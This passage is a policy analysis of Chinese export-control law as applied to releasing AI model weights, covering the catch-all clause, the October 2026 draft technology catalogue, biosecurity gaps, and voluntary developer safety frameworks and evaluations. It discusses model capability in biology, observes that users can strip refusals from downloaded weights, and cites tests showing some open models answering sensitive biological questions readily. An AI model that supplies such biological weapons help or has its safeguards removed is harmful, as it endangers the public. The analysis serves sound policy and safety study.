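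The 2026 licensing catalogue does not seem to have changed this. It grew from about 762 items to about 846, according to China Briefing's *Dual-Use Items and Technology Import/Export License Management Catalogue*. Most of the additions were metals, chemicals and related technology. The biological entries were only rearranged and clarified, and China Briefing reports no new entry for AI or biological software.

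### The catch-all argument

Article 12 of the Export Control Law covers items that are not on any list. An exporter needs a licence if it knows or should know that an item may endanger national security, contribute to weapons of mass destruction or serve terrorism, or if the authorities have notified it of such a risk. Biological weapons are weapons of mass destruction. The argument that this covers weight release has four premises:

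1. Model weights are goods, technology or a service.
2. Posting them on a public website is an export.
3. The developer knows, should know or has had official notice that they may contribute to a biological weapon or to terrorism.
4. No exemption for public information applies.

If all four are true, the developer needs a licence before it posts the weights.

The first premise, that weights count as technology, is the safest. The law does not define technology, but it extends control to "technical materials and other data" related to controlled items. The control list's definition covers specialised knowledge recorded on a disk, which can include weights even though nobody can read them directly. The draft export catalogue of October 2026 also treats the weights of some large models as technology. That catalogue belongs to a different set of rules, but it would be strange for the same ministry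 to call weights technology under one set and not the other.

### Posting as a form of export

The law treats an item as exported when someone transfers it outside mainland China or when a Chinese person or organisation provides it to a foreigner. According to a translator's note, "outside" includes Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan. The State Council adds that donations, exhibitions, cooperation and assistance all count, so it makes no difference that the weights are free.

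A developer in Beijing seems to meet the first definition as soon as it uploads weights to a server abroad. If it uploads them to a site in China, such as ModelScope, nothing leaves the country until a foreigner downloads the file. The second definition is then the relevant one, and the developer could argue that it only posted the file publicly and didn't provide it to anyone in particular.

The licensing system partly supports this reply because it assumes the exporter knows its customer. A single-item licence covers one shipment to one end user. A general licence covers repeated exports for up to three years, but only for exporters with fairly stable channels and end users. Both require documents that identify the end user and the end use. End users must promise not to change the use or pass the item on without permission. An open-weight release goes to thousands of unknown recipients,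 and much of its purpose is to let them pass the file on.

This is consistent with two readings of the law and the regulation. Either public posting was never meant to be an export, or it is an export for which no licence is realistically available, which would turn the licensing rule into a ban.

The best evidence for the stricter reading is the commerce ministry's October 2025 announcement of controls on rare-earth mining and processing technology. Point 6 of Announcement No. 62 exempts technology already in the public domain, but it also provides that anyone who discloses controlled technology to "unspecified" recipients without a licence faces the penalties in Article 34 of the Export Control Law. So the ministry thinks it can punish publication to the whole world under the same law that contains the catch-all clause.

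This supports the argument but does not settle it. The ministry wrote the rule for technology it had named in advance, so owners could look up whether they needed a licence. That it wrote the rule at all suggests that the general definition of export may not have been clear enough. The announcement is also not currently in force, because China suspended the October controls a month later as part of a trade truce with the United States, as Bloomberg reported in *China Formalizes Rare Earth Curbs Suspension After Trade Truce* (2025). The suspension was due to end on 10 November 2026, but the government has since extended it until January 2027, according to the trade policy monitor Global Trade Alert.

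The clause fits a hosted model much better. If a foreign customer of a hosted Model A seems to be working on a weapon, the company knows about the apparent weapons work and which customer is involved.

### What the developer has to know

The third premise is the hardest to assess because one of the clause's thresholds is low and the other is vague. The exporter need only know that the item "may" pose the risk, and "should know" covers some exporters who did not know but ought to have found out.

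Officials clearly do not apply the clause literally. If they did, it would cover nearly every capable model, since every Chinese developer has had the chance to read the AI Safety Governance Framework's warning about weapons misuse. If a general warning were enough to trigger the clause, each new release of Qwen or DeepSeek would need an export licence, and the State Council would be encouraging companies to do something its own export rules forbid.

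So the clause presumably requires something more specific, such as knowledge about a particular recipient or about an unusual ability of the item itself. In ordinary trade, a seller of fermenters might notice that the customer's address belongs to an army. A developer releasing open weights has no customer to check, so it could only know about the model's unusual abilities, and that knowledge would depend largely on tests.

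That gives developers an incentive not to test their models. If Model A's developer tests it on virology problems and records that it beats most experts, a prosecutor could use the record as evidence that the developer knew what the model could do. A rival that never ran the test could say that it didn't know. The words "should know" are meant to rule out this excuse, but they work only if there is an accepted view of what a careful developer would test. The national standard for generative AI services does not provide one for biology.

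The rare-earth announcement suggests a narrower standard. Its rule for unlisted items is also based expressly on Article 12, but applies when the exporter "clearly knows" (明知) that an item will be used for, or will substantially help, rare-earth work abroad. If the ministry took the same approach to AI, a developer would not break the rule unless it actually knew of a weapons use. The ministry might well be stricter about biological weapons than about rare earths, and nothing in the announcement prevents that.

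Official notice removes most of these doubts. If the ministry tells a developer that its model may contribute to biological weapons, the third premise holds regardless of what the developer knew before.

### The exemption for public information

The control list does not apply to public-domain information, technology in basic scientific research or knowledge needed for an ordinary patent application. It defines the public domain as technology or software that is already in open use and that people can use more widely with no restriction other than copyright.

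The exemption covers only technology "already" in the public domain. Weights kept on a company's own servers are not in the public domain before release, so the first developer to post them cannot easily rely on the exemption, though people who later copy the file can. If first publication were exempt, any exporter could escape the controls by publishing its secrets, which the rare-earth announcement is meant to prevent.

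The developer of a general model such as Model A, which learned much of its virology from published papers, could argue that the weights only rearrange public information. This is fair for isolated facts but weaker for the skill of applying them to a failed experiment. A university that built Model C might instead argue that its work is basic research, but the list reserves that term for work with essentially no specific practical aim, and drug design has a practical aim.

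It is also unclear whether these exemptions apply to the catch-all clause. They appear in the notes to the list, while the clause covers items outside it, and neither Article 12 nor the State Council's regulation repeats them. A court might extend them by analogy, since it would make little sense to exempt a published paper on a listed virus and then require a licence for it under the catch-all.

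### Models A and C

| Question | Model A | Model C |
|---|---|---|
| Is it listed technology, with no need for the catch-all? | Very unlikely | Possible, but a stretch |
| Are the weights technology? | Probably | Probably |
| Is posting them an export? | Arguable | Arguable |
| Does the developer know, or should it? | Perhaps, if it has tested virology | Perhaps, since it chose to include viruses |
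| Does a public-information exemption help? | Not much on first release | Not much on first release |

To make a case against Model A's developer, a regulator would need test results showing the model's strength in virology, which the developer might be the only one to know about. Strong general performance would not be enough.

Model C's developer knew that the training set included viruses, and could have realised without running any test that a model of viral sequences might help someone alter a virus. The developer could answer that vaccine researchers need such a model, which is true, but possible uses matter under the catch-all clause as well as intended ones. If the clause covers either release, Model C is the better candidate, despite its small size. Model B's developer would have no reason to apply for a licence on biological grounds, because the clause has no size threshold.

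The law, the regulation and the control list give no guidance on model weights. The academic summary *China's Export Control of Dual Use Items* (Svetlicinii and Wen, 2026) discusses minerals, drones and semiconductors but not AI models. *China's New Export Control Regulations* (Geopolitechs, 2024) focuses on the regulation's reach abroad. Neither reports a case in which the authorities applied the catch-all clause to a published model. The argument that the clause covers model weights is an inference from the wording, and a developer's lawyer could reasonably advise that no licence is necessary.

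Under Article 14 of the regulation, an exporter that cannot tell whether its product is a dual-use item may ask the commerce ministry, which must reply promptly. Model A's developer would have to describe the model's performance and main uses, presumably including its virology scores. Few companies will want to ask if they expect to publish anyway and fear the answer.

### Powers the commerce ministry already has

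The government could restrict a dangerous release without passing a new law. The quickest way is to notify the developer under Article 12. Notification would meet the requirement that the developer know of the risk, but it would not settle whether posting model weights counts as an export.

The ministry can also impose temporary controls on an unlisted item, with approval from the State Council or from both the State Council and the Central Military Commission. Each control lasts up to two years, and the ministry may extend it twice, for a maximum of six years. After that, the ministry must drop the control or put the item on the permanent list. A temporary control on biological design models trained on listed viruses would remove the uncertainty about what a developer should know. If it also mentioned disclosure to unspecified recipients, as the rare-earth announcement did, it would cover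 weight release fairly clearly.

These powers are much less useful after publication. An exporter that discovers a weapons risk, or hears of one from the ministry, must report it and try to reduce the harm. In serious cases, a company that fails to report and has earned little or nothing from the export faces a fine of 500,000 to 3 million yuan. But if a developer reports Model C and deletes its own copy, the copies others have downloaded are unaffected. The regulation also lets the ministry extend its rules to foreigners who pass on certain Chinese items or make products with Chinese technology. According to Geopolitechs, the wording is deliberately loose and gives the government a lot of discretion. The extended rules would be hard to enforce against an anonymous person with a downloaded copy.

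The ministry could also use the same powers for reasons unrelated to biology. Geopolitechs notes that the 2020 law put national security ahead of non-proliferation, reversing the earlier order, and that China has since used export controls more often to respond to American sanctions. Svetlicinii and Wen likewise describe the national security criteria as flexible enough to create risks for companies. The first ground in the catch-all clause is danger to "national security or interest", which the ministry could cite if it wanted to keep Model B away from foreign competitors.

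## The draft export catalogue of October 2026 and the release of large-model weights

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on some large AI models, and the controls would apply to publishing a model's weights. Whether a model is covered reportedly depends on its size, computing power, ranking and training data. The same proposal would ban exports of certain pathogen technology to protect biosecurity. That ban comes under biomedicine, however, and probably does not cover AI models.

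### How the draft came about

The plan became public in July 2026, the same month Xi endorsed open source in Shanghai. TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that the commerce ministry was consulting major AI and semiconductor companies about tighter controls. Officials had started work on the draft in the first half of the year, according to 玉渊谭天's *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, a commentary from a social media account linked to the state broadcaster.

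Two lawyers from the Dacheng firm in Beijing who took part in the discussions told 玉渊谭天 that the published draft had changed some AI entries from a version a few months earlier to keep up with the industry, and that it reflected many of the companies' concerns. So the companies that the limits would affect had some influence over where the ministries set them.

荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, a feature for the magazine 南风窗, argues that a failed takeover also gave the new controls an important push. Manus, a start-up that had developed an AI agent in China, moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in the summer of 2025. That December, Meta announced that it would buy Manus for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Chinese authorities investigated and, in April 2026, ordered the parties to undo the deal. The case raised the question of how to stop a company from developing technology in China,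 moving abroad and selling itself to a foreign buyer. Several of the new rules closely fit that problem, which is unrelated to weapons.

### A draft list and a duty already in force

The Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export is much older than the current models. Companies may not export a prohibited technology, and they need a licence to export a restricted one. The Foreign Trade Law lets the commerce ministry write and revise the list with other departments, so a final version would bind companies.

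This system runs alongside the one under the Export Control Law, which contains the dual-use list and the catch-all clause. *AI 企业出海（三）* (刘, 蒋 and colleagues, 2026), a guide by lawyers at Han Kun, describes the two as parallel but not fully overlapping. The 2023 edition of the catalogue places technology with both military and civilian uses under the export control system.

In Announcement No. 48, the commerce ministry (商务部, 2026) asks for comments on 40 technologies that the ministries want to add to the catalogue. It also requires companies to register exports of those technologies in the meantime.

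| | Draft additions to the catalogue | Interim registration |
|---|---|---|
| Status | A proposal, open for comment until 15 November 2026 | In force since 16 October 2026 |
| Duty for restricted technology | Obtain a licence before export | Register before export |
| Duty for prohibited technology | Do not export | Register before export |
| Duration | Until the ministries revise it again | Until the revised catalogue takes effect |

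Of the 40 technologies, 23 are in AI, 12 in solar power and five in biomedicine. The ministries would prohibit exports of 14 and restrict exports of the other 26.

Under the announcement, a company has to register in four situations:

1. It transfers ownership of the technology abroad.
2. It licenses technology in China for use abroad.
3. The technology's owner or actual controller becomes a foreign party.
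4. The ministry tells it to register.

The company must identify itself and the recipient, and state the destination, the technology, its purpose and the expected value of the export. It decides for itself whether its technology is on the list. The announcement contains no penalty for failing to register and no provision for officials to refuse a registration.

Registration may still involve more than filling in a form. Yicai's *细胞基因治疗和小核酸药迎出口新规，跨境交易安全边界如何定？* (2026) quotes a lawyer, Wang Han, who expects officials to look closely at biotechnology contracts that are called licences but actually transfer ownership. The ministry also says that registration is partly meant to prevent potential export risks. An official alarmed by something in a form could use other powers, including the catch-all clause.

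The first and third situations match the Manus case. An open-weight release fits the second, because an open licence gives anyone, anywhere, permission to use the model. But the form, like the licences under the Export Control Law, assumes a known recipient. The expected value is presumably zero.

The ministries consider 14 technologies too dangerous or too valuable to export, yet until the final catalogue takes effect, this announcement only requires companies to register before exporting them. Other laws may already forbid particular exports.

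### Which models the draft would restrict

According to 荣, the draft restricts the core technology of a large model that meets any one of three tests:

- the model took at least 10^26 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) to train
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters
- its capabilities rank among the top ten in the world

玉渊谭天 gives the same three tests. 财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) also reports the limit of 2 trillion parameters.

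The parameter test is the easiest to apply, since a developer knows how many parameters its model has. 荣 names Moonshot's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 as Chinese models above the limit. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, is below it. These counts appear to be of total parameters. If the test counted only active parameters, it would cover almost no models.

The ranking test is harder to apply. Neither 荣 nor 玉渊谭天 reports whose ranking counts, and different rankings put the same models in different orders. A developer also needs to know before release whether it must apply for a licence, but a model is normally ranked only after people have been able to try it. Its rank then changes as rivals release new models, so the same weights could meet the test in October and fail it in December. DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation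 models, advanced agents* (2026) predicts that the draft will give Chinese companies more clearly defined restrictions, which is true of the numerical limits but not of the ranking test.

The reported wording of the ranking test is about a model's general level of capability, and 荣 applies it that way to DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A company with a mediocre general model would therefore have little reason to check a virology ranking before posting it. One could still read the test as covering specialised abilities too. Model A might then count if it were among the world's ten best models at virology, and Model C if it were among the ten best at designing proteins.

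The draft would also prohibit exports of large models that provide services after training on China's "core data", and restrict exports of those trained on its "important data". Under the Data Security Law of 2021, core data bears on national security, the lifelines of the economy, important aspects of people's livelihood or major public interests. Important data is a broader, less sensitive class, which regional and sectoral authorities identify in their own lists. According to 玉渊谭天, both controls apply to models of any size.

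Among the reported AI entries, only these tests could make biological training data relevant to whether a model needs a licence. If the authorities classified certain pathogen sequences as important data, a model trained on them might need a licence even with only 7 billion parameters. They could start from the lists of "important biological resource data" that the Biosecurity Law already provides for. But both of the draft's data tests concern *China's* data, and Model C could have been trained on viral genomes published by researchers around the world. It is also doubtful that Model C would count as a "large model".

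Even if these tests covered Model C, it would be because of where its data came from. A model trained on confidential records of Chinese rice varieties could need a licence for the same reason, while one trained on public genomes of dangerous viruses might not.

The draft also restricts some AI agents, which matter here because an agent can operate biological design tools for someone who lacks the skill to do so. 荣 lists three main tests, any one of which is enough:

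| Ability | Reported limit |
|---|---|
| Planning | Breaks a task into a chain of at least 20 steps, with 80% accuracy in doing so and 90% success on the steps |
| Teamwork | At least 60 agents working at once, taking at most twice as long as one agent, with 85% consistency |
| Use of tools | At least 200 outside tools, with 90% accuracy in choosing them and 90% success when combining three or more |

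The tests measure how many steps or tools an agent can handle, so an agent good enough to run a complicated biology project could well meet the first or third, but so could one that books business trips. An agent's purpose matters only for the ban, which covers high-performing agents built specifically or mainly for critical infrastructure, defence, core government work and similarly sensitive uses. A public health laboratory might conceivably count as one of these, but the ban would then protect the laboratory's technology from foreigners and would not cover an agent that helps an outsider with virology.

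### The arithmetic for the three releases

A common rule of thumb for the operations needed to train a model is:

operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

When the model makes a prediction, each active parameter is used in about two operations per token, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to correct the parameters takes roughly four more. For Model A, the total is 6 × 50 billion × 40 trillion, or 1.2 × 10^25 operations.

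| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training operations | 1.2 × 10^25 | 2.4 × 10^25 | 3.8 × 10^23 |
| Share of the 10^26 limit | 12% | 24% | 0.4% |
| Total parameters | 1 trillion | 2.5 trillion | 7 billion |
| Reaches the 2 trillion limit | No | Yes | No |

Only Model B meets either numerical test, and it meets only the one for parameters. It would need a licence even if its training data contained no biology. Model A does well on virology questions but has half the parameters required and ranks outside every global top ten. Model C could use 250 times as many operations in training and still fall just short of the limit.

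The rule of thumb covers a single main training run. Developers also use computing power on later stages, such as training a model by trial and error to solve problems, and the total would be higher if officials counted them. To bring the total to 10^26, Model B's later stages would have to use more than three times as much computing power as its main run, and Model A's more than seven times as much. That is possible, but whether a model reached 10^26 would still depend on the developer's computing budget, not on what the model could do with a virus.

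The two numerical tests can give very different results because only active parameters count towards training operations. Model B has 2.5 trillion parameters, but only 80 billion are active, so it would need about 208 trillion training tokens to reach the limit on operations, over four times as many as it was trained on.

A developer could avoid the parameter limit by designing its next model with 1.9 trillion parameters. This would be a reasonable commercial decision and might hardly affect the model's abilities. Any numerical limit has this problem, but it is worse when the number has so little to do with the danger. Larger general models tend to know more and reason better, so size has some connection with their biological risk, but the connection is much weaker for biological design models such as Model C.

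### What a licence would mean for Model B

The commerce ministry's spokesperson explained the draft in answers that 华尔街见闻's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026) carries in full. The spokesperson said the basic question for any kind of overseas business is whether restricted technology moves from inside China to outside. The spokesperson then went through several cases, which would apply to Model B as follows.

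| What Model B's developer does | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Posts the weights for anyone to download | An export, with automatic licensing |
| Runs the model in its own cloud abroad | An export, which may qualify for automatic licensing |
| Installs the model on a foreign customer's servers | An export, normally with an ordinary licence |
| Sells access through an API, website, app or online software | Outside the controls on model technology |
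| Offers a lightweight version that runs on the user's own device | Outside the controls on model technology |

The first row settles whether open-sourcing is an export under this system, a question that remains arguable under the Export Control Law. The ministry lists open-sourcing AI technology among the "technology exports" that will receive easier treatment, so it evidently regards open-sourcing as an export. Model weights must count as technology too, or installing a model abroad would not need a licence. The spokesperson's examples make it hard to argue that weights are instead a product made with listed technology, which the ministry would not control.

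Automatic licensing is meant to be very quick. The ministry describes it as 即报即出, roughly "report it and export it", and Xinhua reports the same promise. Model B's developer would apply, receive the licence almost at once and post the weights. The ministry does not mention a safety test as a condition, on biology or anything else. But it says the system would "basically" work this way, which leaves officials some room to delay an unusual case.

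The main practical effect on Model B would therefore be to give the ministry advance notice. That could be useful, because officials could still ask questions or use another power to stop the release. But the ministry would receive notice of large or top-ranked models whether or not they had any biological capabilities, and the developers of Models A and C would have no reason to notify it.

The licensing rules also make it easier to release weights to the whole world than to transfer them to one customer. Suppose a hospital group in Brazil wants to run Model B on its own servers and the developer has not published the weights. The developer would normally need an ordinary licence to transfer them, even though it knows who the customer is and could limit use by contract. If it published the weights instead, it would get an automatic licence, and the hospital group could download them like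 anyone else.

This is backwards from the standpoint of biological misuse, since officials can check one hospital group but not a million anonymous downloads. The ministry would ease the rules for deployment in a company's own cloud because it considers the risk there relatively controllable. It would ease them for open-sourcing to support an open-source ecosystem, which is unrelated to how much control anyone keeps.

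The ministry promises more support for exports within the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization when members need the technology for training, sharing and joint rule-making. This fits China's diplomacy towards developing countries, and the ministry again sets no condition about biological misuse.

The AI controls do not cover technology that has already entered the public domain through open-sourcing or academic papers. 荣 expects this to exempt the published versions of Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max despite their size. It would also exempt DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which 荣 places in the global top ten, because its full weights are already on Hugging Face under a permissive licence. ERNIE 5.0 is closed, so it does not qualify for this exemption.

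The exemption is not entirely clear about later versions of public models. If a Chinese company trained Kimi K3 further on virology papers and posted the result, most of the work would already be public, but the new parameters would not. The safest course would be to apply for an automatic licence, which the company would need because the model has 2 trillion parameters. It would need no licence to train and post a smaller public model outside the top ten in the same way.

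For a company like Model B's developer, the draft mainly affects sales and private deployments. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) likewise reports that the proposals cover overseas deployment of restricted models and exclude access through APIs. The company would not need an export licence to offer its hosted service abroad, so someone planning misuse there could still use it, although the company could close the account.

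### Malicious code as the example of dangerous AI

The ministry presents the AI controls partly as a safety measure. In *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports*, Chan (2026) highlights concern about "misuse and abuse", and the spokesperson speaks of keeping AI under human control. The examples all concern hacking. The draft would prohibit exports of technology that uses AI to generate malicious code and to mutate it, presumably so that security software doesn't recognise it. It would restrict exports of AI technology that helps find security flaws.

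The spokesperson says that attackers could use malicious-code technology against critical infrastructure, defence and core government systems, and that if "non-state actors or malicious entities" obtained it, the harm could extend to the common security of humanity. Almost the same argument could apply to a model that helps terrorists with a pathogen. The AI Safety Governance Framework had already made that argument, but the commerce ministry's explanation of its AI entries does not mention biological, chemical or nuclear weapons.

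The hacking entries cover technologies by what they can do, regardless of model size. A model built to write malware could fall under the ban even if it had only 7 billion parameters. The draft therefore already contains the kind of rule that a biological entry would need, one that bans a technology because of a dangerous ability.

The ministries would not need new legal powers to add an entry for models that can design modified versions of dangerous viruses. The principles at the front of the catalogue's 2023 edition allow them to prohibit exports to protect national security, human health or safety, or the life and health of animals and plants. They can also prohibit an export because a treaty requires it. The entry would easily fit the national security and human health grounds, and perhaps the treaty ground as well, given China's duties under the Biological Weapons Convention.

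Such an entry would have to put these models in the prohibited class or exclude them from automatic licensing. If the ministries only restricted them, a developer could open-source its model and receive a licence almost immediately under the proposed terms. The draft's entry on finding security flaws already has this problem, because that technology is only restricted and publishing it to everyone would apparently qualify for automatic licensing. Malicious-code technology would not qualify, because its export is prohibited and cannot be licensed.

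It is unclear why the ministries covered hacking but not biology. They may think biological tools with weapons potential belong on the dual-use list. The 2023 edition of the catalogue refers such technology to that list, but the list has no entry for biological software either. The ministries may also have better evidence about hacking, where AI has already helped real attackers. Or the experts and companies they consulted may not have raised biology.

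### The pathogen ban

The five biomedical technologies come from three fields: cell and gene therapy, small nucleic acid drugs (which switch off or turn down particular genes) and pathogenic microorganisms. The ministries would prohibit the export of three and restrict the export of two, according to 财新网's *禁止出口目录拟增列部分生物医药技术，涉及CGT、小核酸等* (2026).

The draft's clearest biological justification is for its ban on exporting pathogen technology, which the spokesperson defends on the grounds that the technology directly affects human health and national biosecurity. The ban is meant to help build a biosecurity barrier and protect the health of all humanity.

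Liu (2026), in *China looks to ban foreign acquisitions of critical biopharma platforms*, describes the item as pathogen "gain-of-function" platforms. Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new or stronger ability. Some of it is harmless and routine, but the term is best known for experiments that make a virus spread more easily or cause worse disease. A "platform" in biotechnology is usually a set of methods, materials and know-how that a company can reuse for different products.

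Zhu Haidan, an analyst at the consultancy Frost & Sullivan, told Yicai that the pathogen item is mainly about the spread of specific high-risk technology, while the items on gene therapy and nucleic acid drugs protect industrial interests. The exceptions support this view. A Chinese company that owns a gene therapy platform could still license it abroad or use it to do research for foreign clients, provided it did not sell the platform. Exporters of restricted biomedical technologies would also get automatic licences for public health emergencies, humanitarian aid and joint research that uses overseas resources. Those licences would not cover pathogen technology, which is prohibited.

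This makes the pathogen ban stricter than anything the draft applies to the weights of a general model. Whether it could cover Model C depends on how broadly one reads the item. If a company sold a foreign buyer a complete system for modifying pathogens, with laboratory methods, cell lines and a specialised model, the model would plausibly be part of the platform. An official would have good reason to object if the company posted that model online by itself.

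The argument is much weaker for Model C on its own. It is a general biological design model, and its developer has not tied it to any experiment on a pathogen. The draft lists the item under biomedical technologies and has a separate group for AI. The ministry does not mention models or software in explaining the pathogen ban, or biology in explaining the AI entries. Officials who wanted to ban exports of biological design models would surely have said so, since many researchers publish such models and would otherwise not know that the ban applied to them.

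Model A is an even poorer fit. It can answer questions about viruses, but few people would call a general chatbot a gain-of-function platform, even if its answers were very good.

If an official applied the ban to Model C, then once the catalogue took effect, the developer could not post the weights anywhere that foreigners could download them, and automatic licensing would not help. It is also doubtful that the developer could rely on the exemption for technology already in the public domain, even for weights it had released earlier, because the announcement states that exemption for AI but does not repeat it for biomedicine. Officials would probably make allowances for public technology in practice, though, since a ban on "exporting" a method that anyone can read in a journal would make little sense.

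Neither the AI half nor the biomedical half of the draft clearly covers Model C, but together they come close. The AI half has a workable definition of exporting weights, and the biomedical half contains the biological reason for a ban.

### The first registrations and the open questions

玉渊谭天 reported that by 22 October, six days after the announcement, DeepSeek and MiniMax had both used the interim registration and then completed open-source releases and overseas licensing. The commentary was responding to fears that China was cutting off AI exports, so it had a strong incentive to choose reassuring examples. But the companies could easily contradict the basic facts if they were false.

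These two cases support the reading that companies should register open-weight releases. They also suggest that registration takes days at most. The commentary does not name the models or report any examination of their abilities. The registrations also do not show that both models met one of the draft's tests, since each company judges for itself and a cautious one may register when unsure.

The public could comment until 15 November by email, fax or letter. The ministries invited views on the choice of technologies, the numerical limits, the controls and the easier procedures, so a biosecurity researcher could have proposed a test for biological ability. According to the Dacheng lawyers, companies were most interested in clearer operating instructions. Such instructions are needed because the draft does not say which ranking the ranking test uses, which stages of training count towards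 the limit on operations, or how developers who cannot name a recipient should complete the registration form.

The announcement sets no date for the final catalogue, and the duty to register continues until it takes effect. A developer in Model B's position has to register its release and can then post the weights. The developers of Models A and C can post theirs without registering, unless the ministry tells them to register under the fourth of its registration situations, which does not limit its reasons for doing so.

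## What Chinese developers test before releasing weights

Chinese law does not clearly restrict publishing a model because of biological risk, so the decision rests largely with developers. Several have promised to manage severe risks, and in August 2026 Z.AI held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks over concerns about hacking. No Chinese developer seems to have delayed or withheld a model over biological risks, although tests in 2026 found that a leading Chinese open-weight model answered sensitive biological questions more readily than the best American models.

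### Voluntary promises

Zhipu, the Beijing company now called Z.AI, was one of 16 companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. The signatories promised to set thresholds beyond which they would consider a severe risk intolerable unless they had adequately reduced it, according to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024). They could base the thresholds on a model's capabilities, an estimate of the risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people would use the model. Each company therefore sets its own thresholds, and the commitments do not specifically require one for biology.

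Chinese companies made similar promises at home. In December 2024 the AI Industry Alliance, a trade body, published safety commitments that 17 companies signed, including Zhipu, Alibaba and DeepSeek. They promised, among other things, to maintain safety teams and test their models for risks. The alliance has since revised the text. A company that breaks these promises, or the Seoul ones, may be embarrassed but faces no legal penalty.

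The alliance also helps recruit companies for safety tests by CAICT, a research institute under the industry ministry, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. In July 2025 CAICT released results for 15 models: two from DeepSeek, nine from Alibaba's Qwen series and four from Zhipu. It rated nine as medium risk and four as lower risk. CAICT reports most test results anonymously, so someone choosing a model usually cannot find out which ones did badly.

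According to Concordia AI, CAICT has observed that Chinese tests emphasise compliance with domestic rules, while foreign tests emphasise severe risks from advanced models. The assessment that Chinese companies file for their public services fits this description, since it has no category for biological weapons.

Some developers have published plans for identifying and responding to severe risks. Bengio and colleagues find that most such plans cover CBRN weapons, though they differ in where they set thresholds and how often they require tests. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (December 2025), which grades developers on safety, found that Z.AI and the American company xAI had disclosed more than before about how they assess risk. Reviewers still found the industry's disclosures inadequate.

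DeepSeek has done worse, receiving a failing grade in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), along with xAI and the French company Mistral. The index covers six areas of safety, so the grade reflects how DeepSeek manages risk in general, not how dangerous its models are in biology.

### Red and yellow lines

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a government-backed research institute, and Concordia AI wrote China's most detailed voluntary framework for severe AI risks. They published the first version in July 2025 and the second in July 2026. The framework sets "red lines", outcomes that no developer should accept, and "yellow lines", early warnings that a developer should strengthen its safeguards. It has separate red lines for biological threats, chemical risks, hacking, large-scale manipulation and loss of control.

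The framework is mostly designed for models that the developer still controls. Its measures for a model that has crossed a yellow line include checking customers' identities, filtering questions and answers, and overseeing how people use the model. None of these works for downloaded weights. Concordia AI and Z.AI therefore published a companion framework in November 2026, in which Tse and colleagues adapt the same lines to open-weight models.

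They recommend judging four things together:

- the settings in which people will run the model
- who might misuse it
- what it would enable them to do
- how well society could withstand the harm

For biology, the last of these includes whether companies that make DNA to order check the sequences customers request. A model that is unacceptable when few of these companies run checks might therefore be acceptable if all of them did.

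Model A's developer has to use judgement, because there is no set virology score above which it must keep the weights private. Tse and colleagues say the threshold for dangerous ability should be lower for an open-weight model than for a hosted one, because the developer cannot choose who gets the weights. They also recommend assessing both how the model behaves on the day of release and how capable a well-resourced group could make it by training it further.

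The developer then places the model in one of three zones.

| Zone | Advice on the weights |
|---|---|
| Green | Release them in full, provided that the risk is broadly acceptable even from copies without safeguards |
| Yellow | Release them in stages or only to approved users, or offer a hosted service while evaluation continues |
| Red | Suspend the release and evaluate the model again |

The red zone includes models that cross the biological red line, so this amounts to advice to withhold weights on biological grounds, which the official AI Safety Governance Framework has not clearly given. However, the advice comes from a safety organisation and one company. Other developers are free to ignore it, and Z.AI is not legally bound by it either.

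The companion framework covers general-purpose models that approach the frontier "in risk-relevant domains". It covers Model A because of that model's strength in virology. Model B would need an assessment if it is near the frontier in any such domain, although its size alone would not put it in the yellow or red zone. Model C is outside the framework because it is not a general-purpose model.

### What the models know

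A biological test can measure whether a model contains particular knowledge, whether it refuses to share it, or whether its answers help someone make progress in a laboratory. A good result on one is weak evidence about the others, because a model can refuse to share extensive knowledge or answer every question but give wrong answers. Knowledge is the more lasting concern with open weights, since users can remove refusals.

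On general science, the best Chinese open models are close to the best American ones. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US government's standards institute, tested several on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the scores were:

| Model | Weights | Correct answers |
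|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | Closed | 95.5% |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.AI) | Open | 91.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | Closed | 90.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open | 90.4% |

The margin of error is about two percentage points, so the last three models are effectively tied. CAISI considered GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model in the world when it was released in June 2026. But CAISI rated it equal overall to an OpenAI model from December 2025, so the tie on this test makes the gap look smaller than it is.

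GPQA does not cover practical laboratory know-how. The non-profit SaferAI ran a test that came closer to doing so, and found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

Shanghai AI Laboratory had found signs of the same problem a year earlier. In its first test report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), it assessed leading models in seven areas of risk. None crossed a red line, but the laboratory could not rule out the yellow zone for most of them on biological and chemical risks, and many combined extensive dual-use knowledge with inadequate safeguards. This is a cautious finding, and the models are now well over a year old. A February 2026 update with the same title covered five risks, but not biological or chemical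 ones.

### What the models refuse

CAISI also asked the models a private set of sensitive biological questions. GLM-5.2 answered more of them, and in more detail, than the American models. It answered fewer than the other Chinese models tested, which were apparently DeepSeek's. CAISI measured how fully the models complied and how much relevant detail they gave, but did not check whether the answers were correct.

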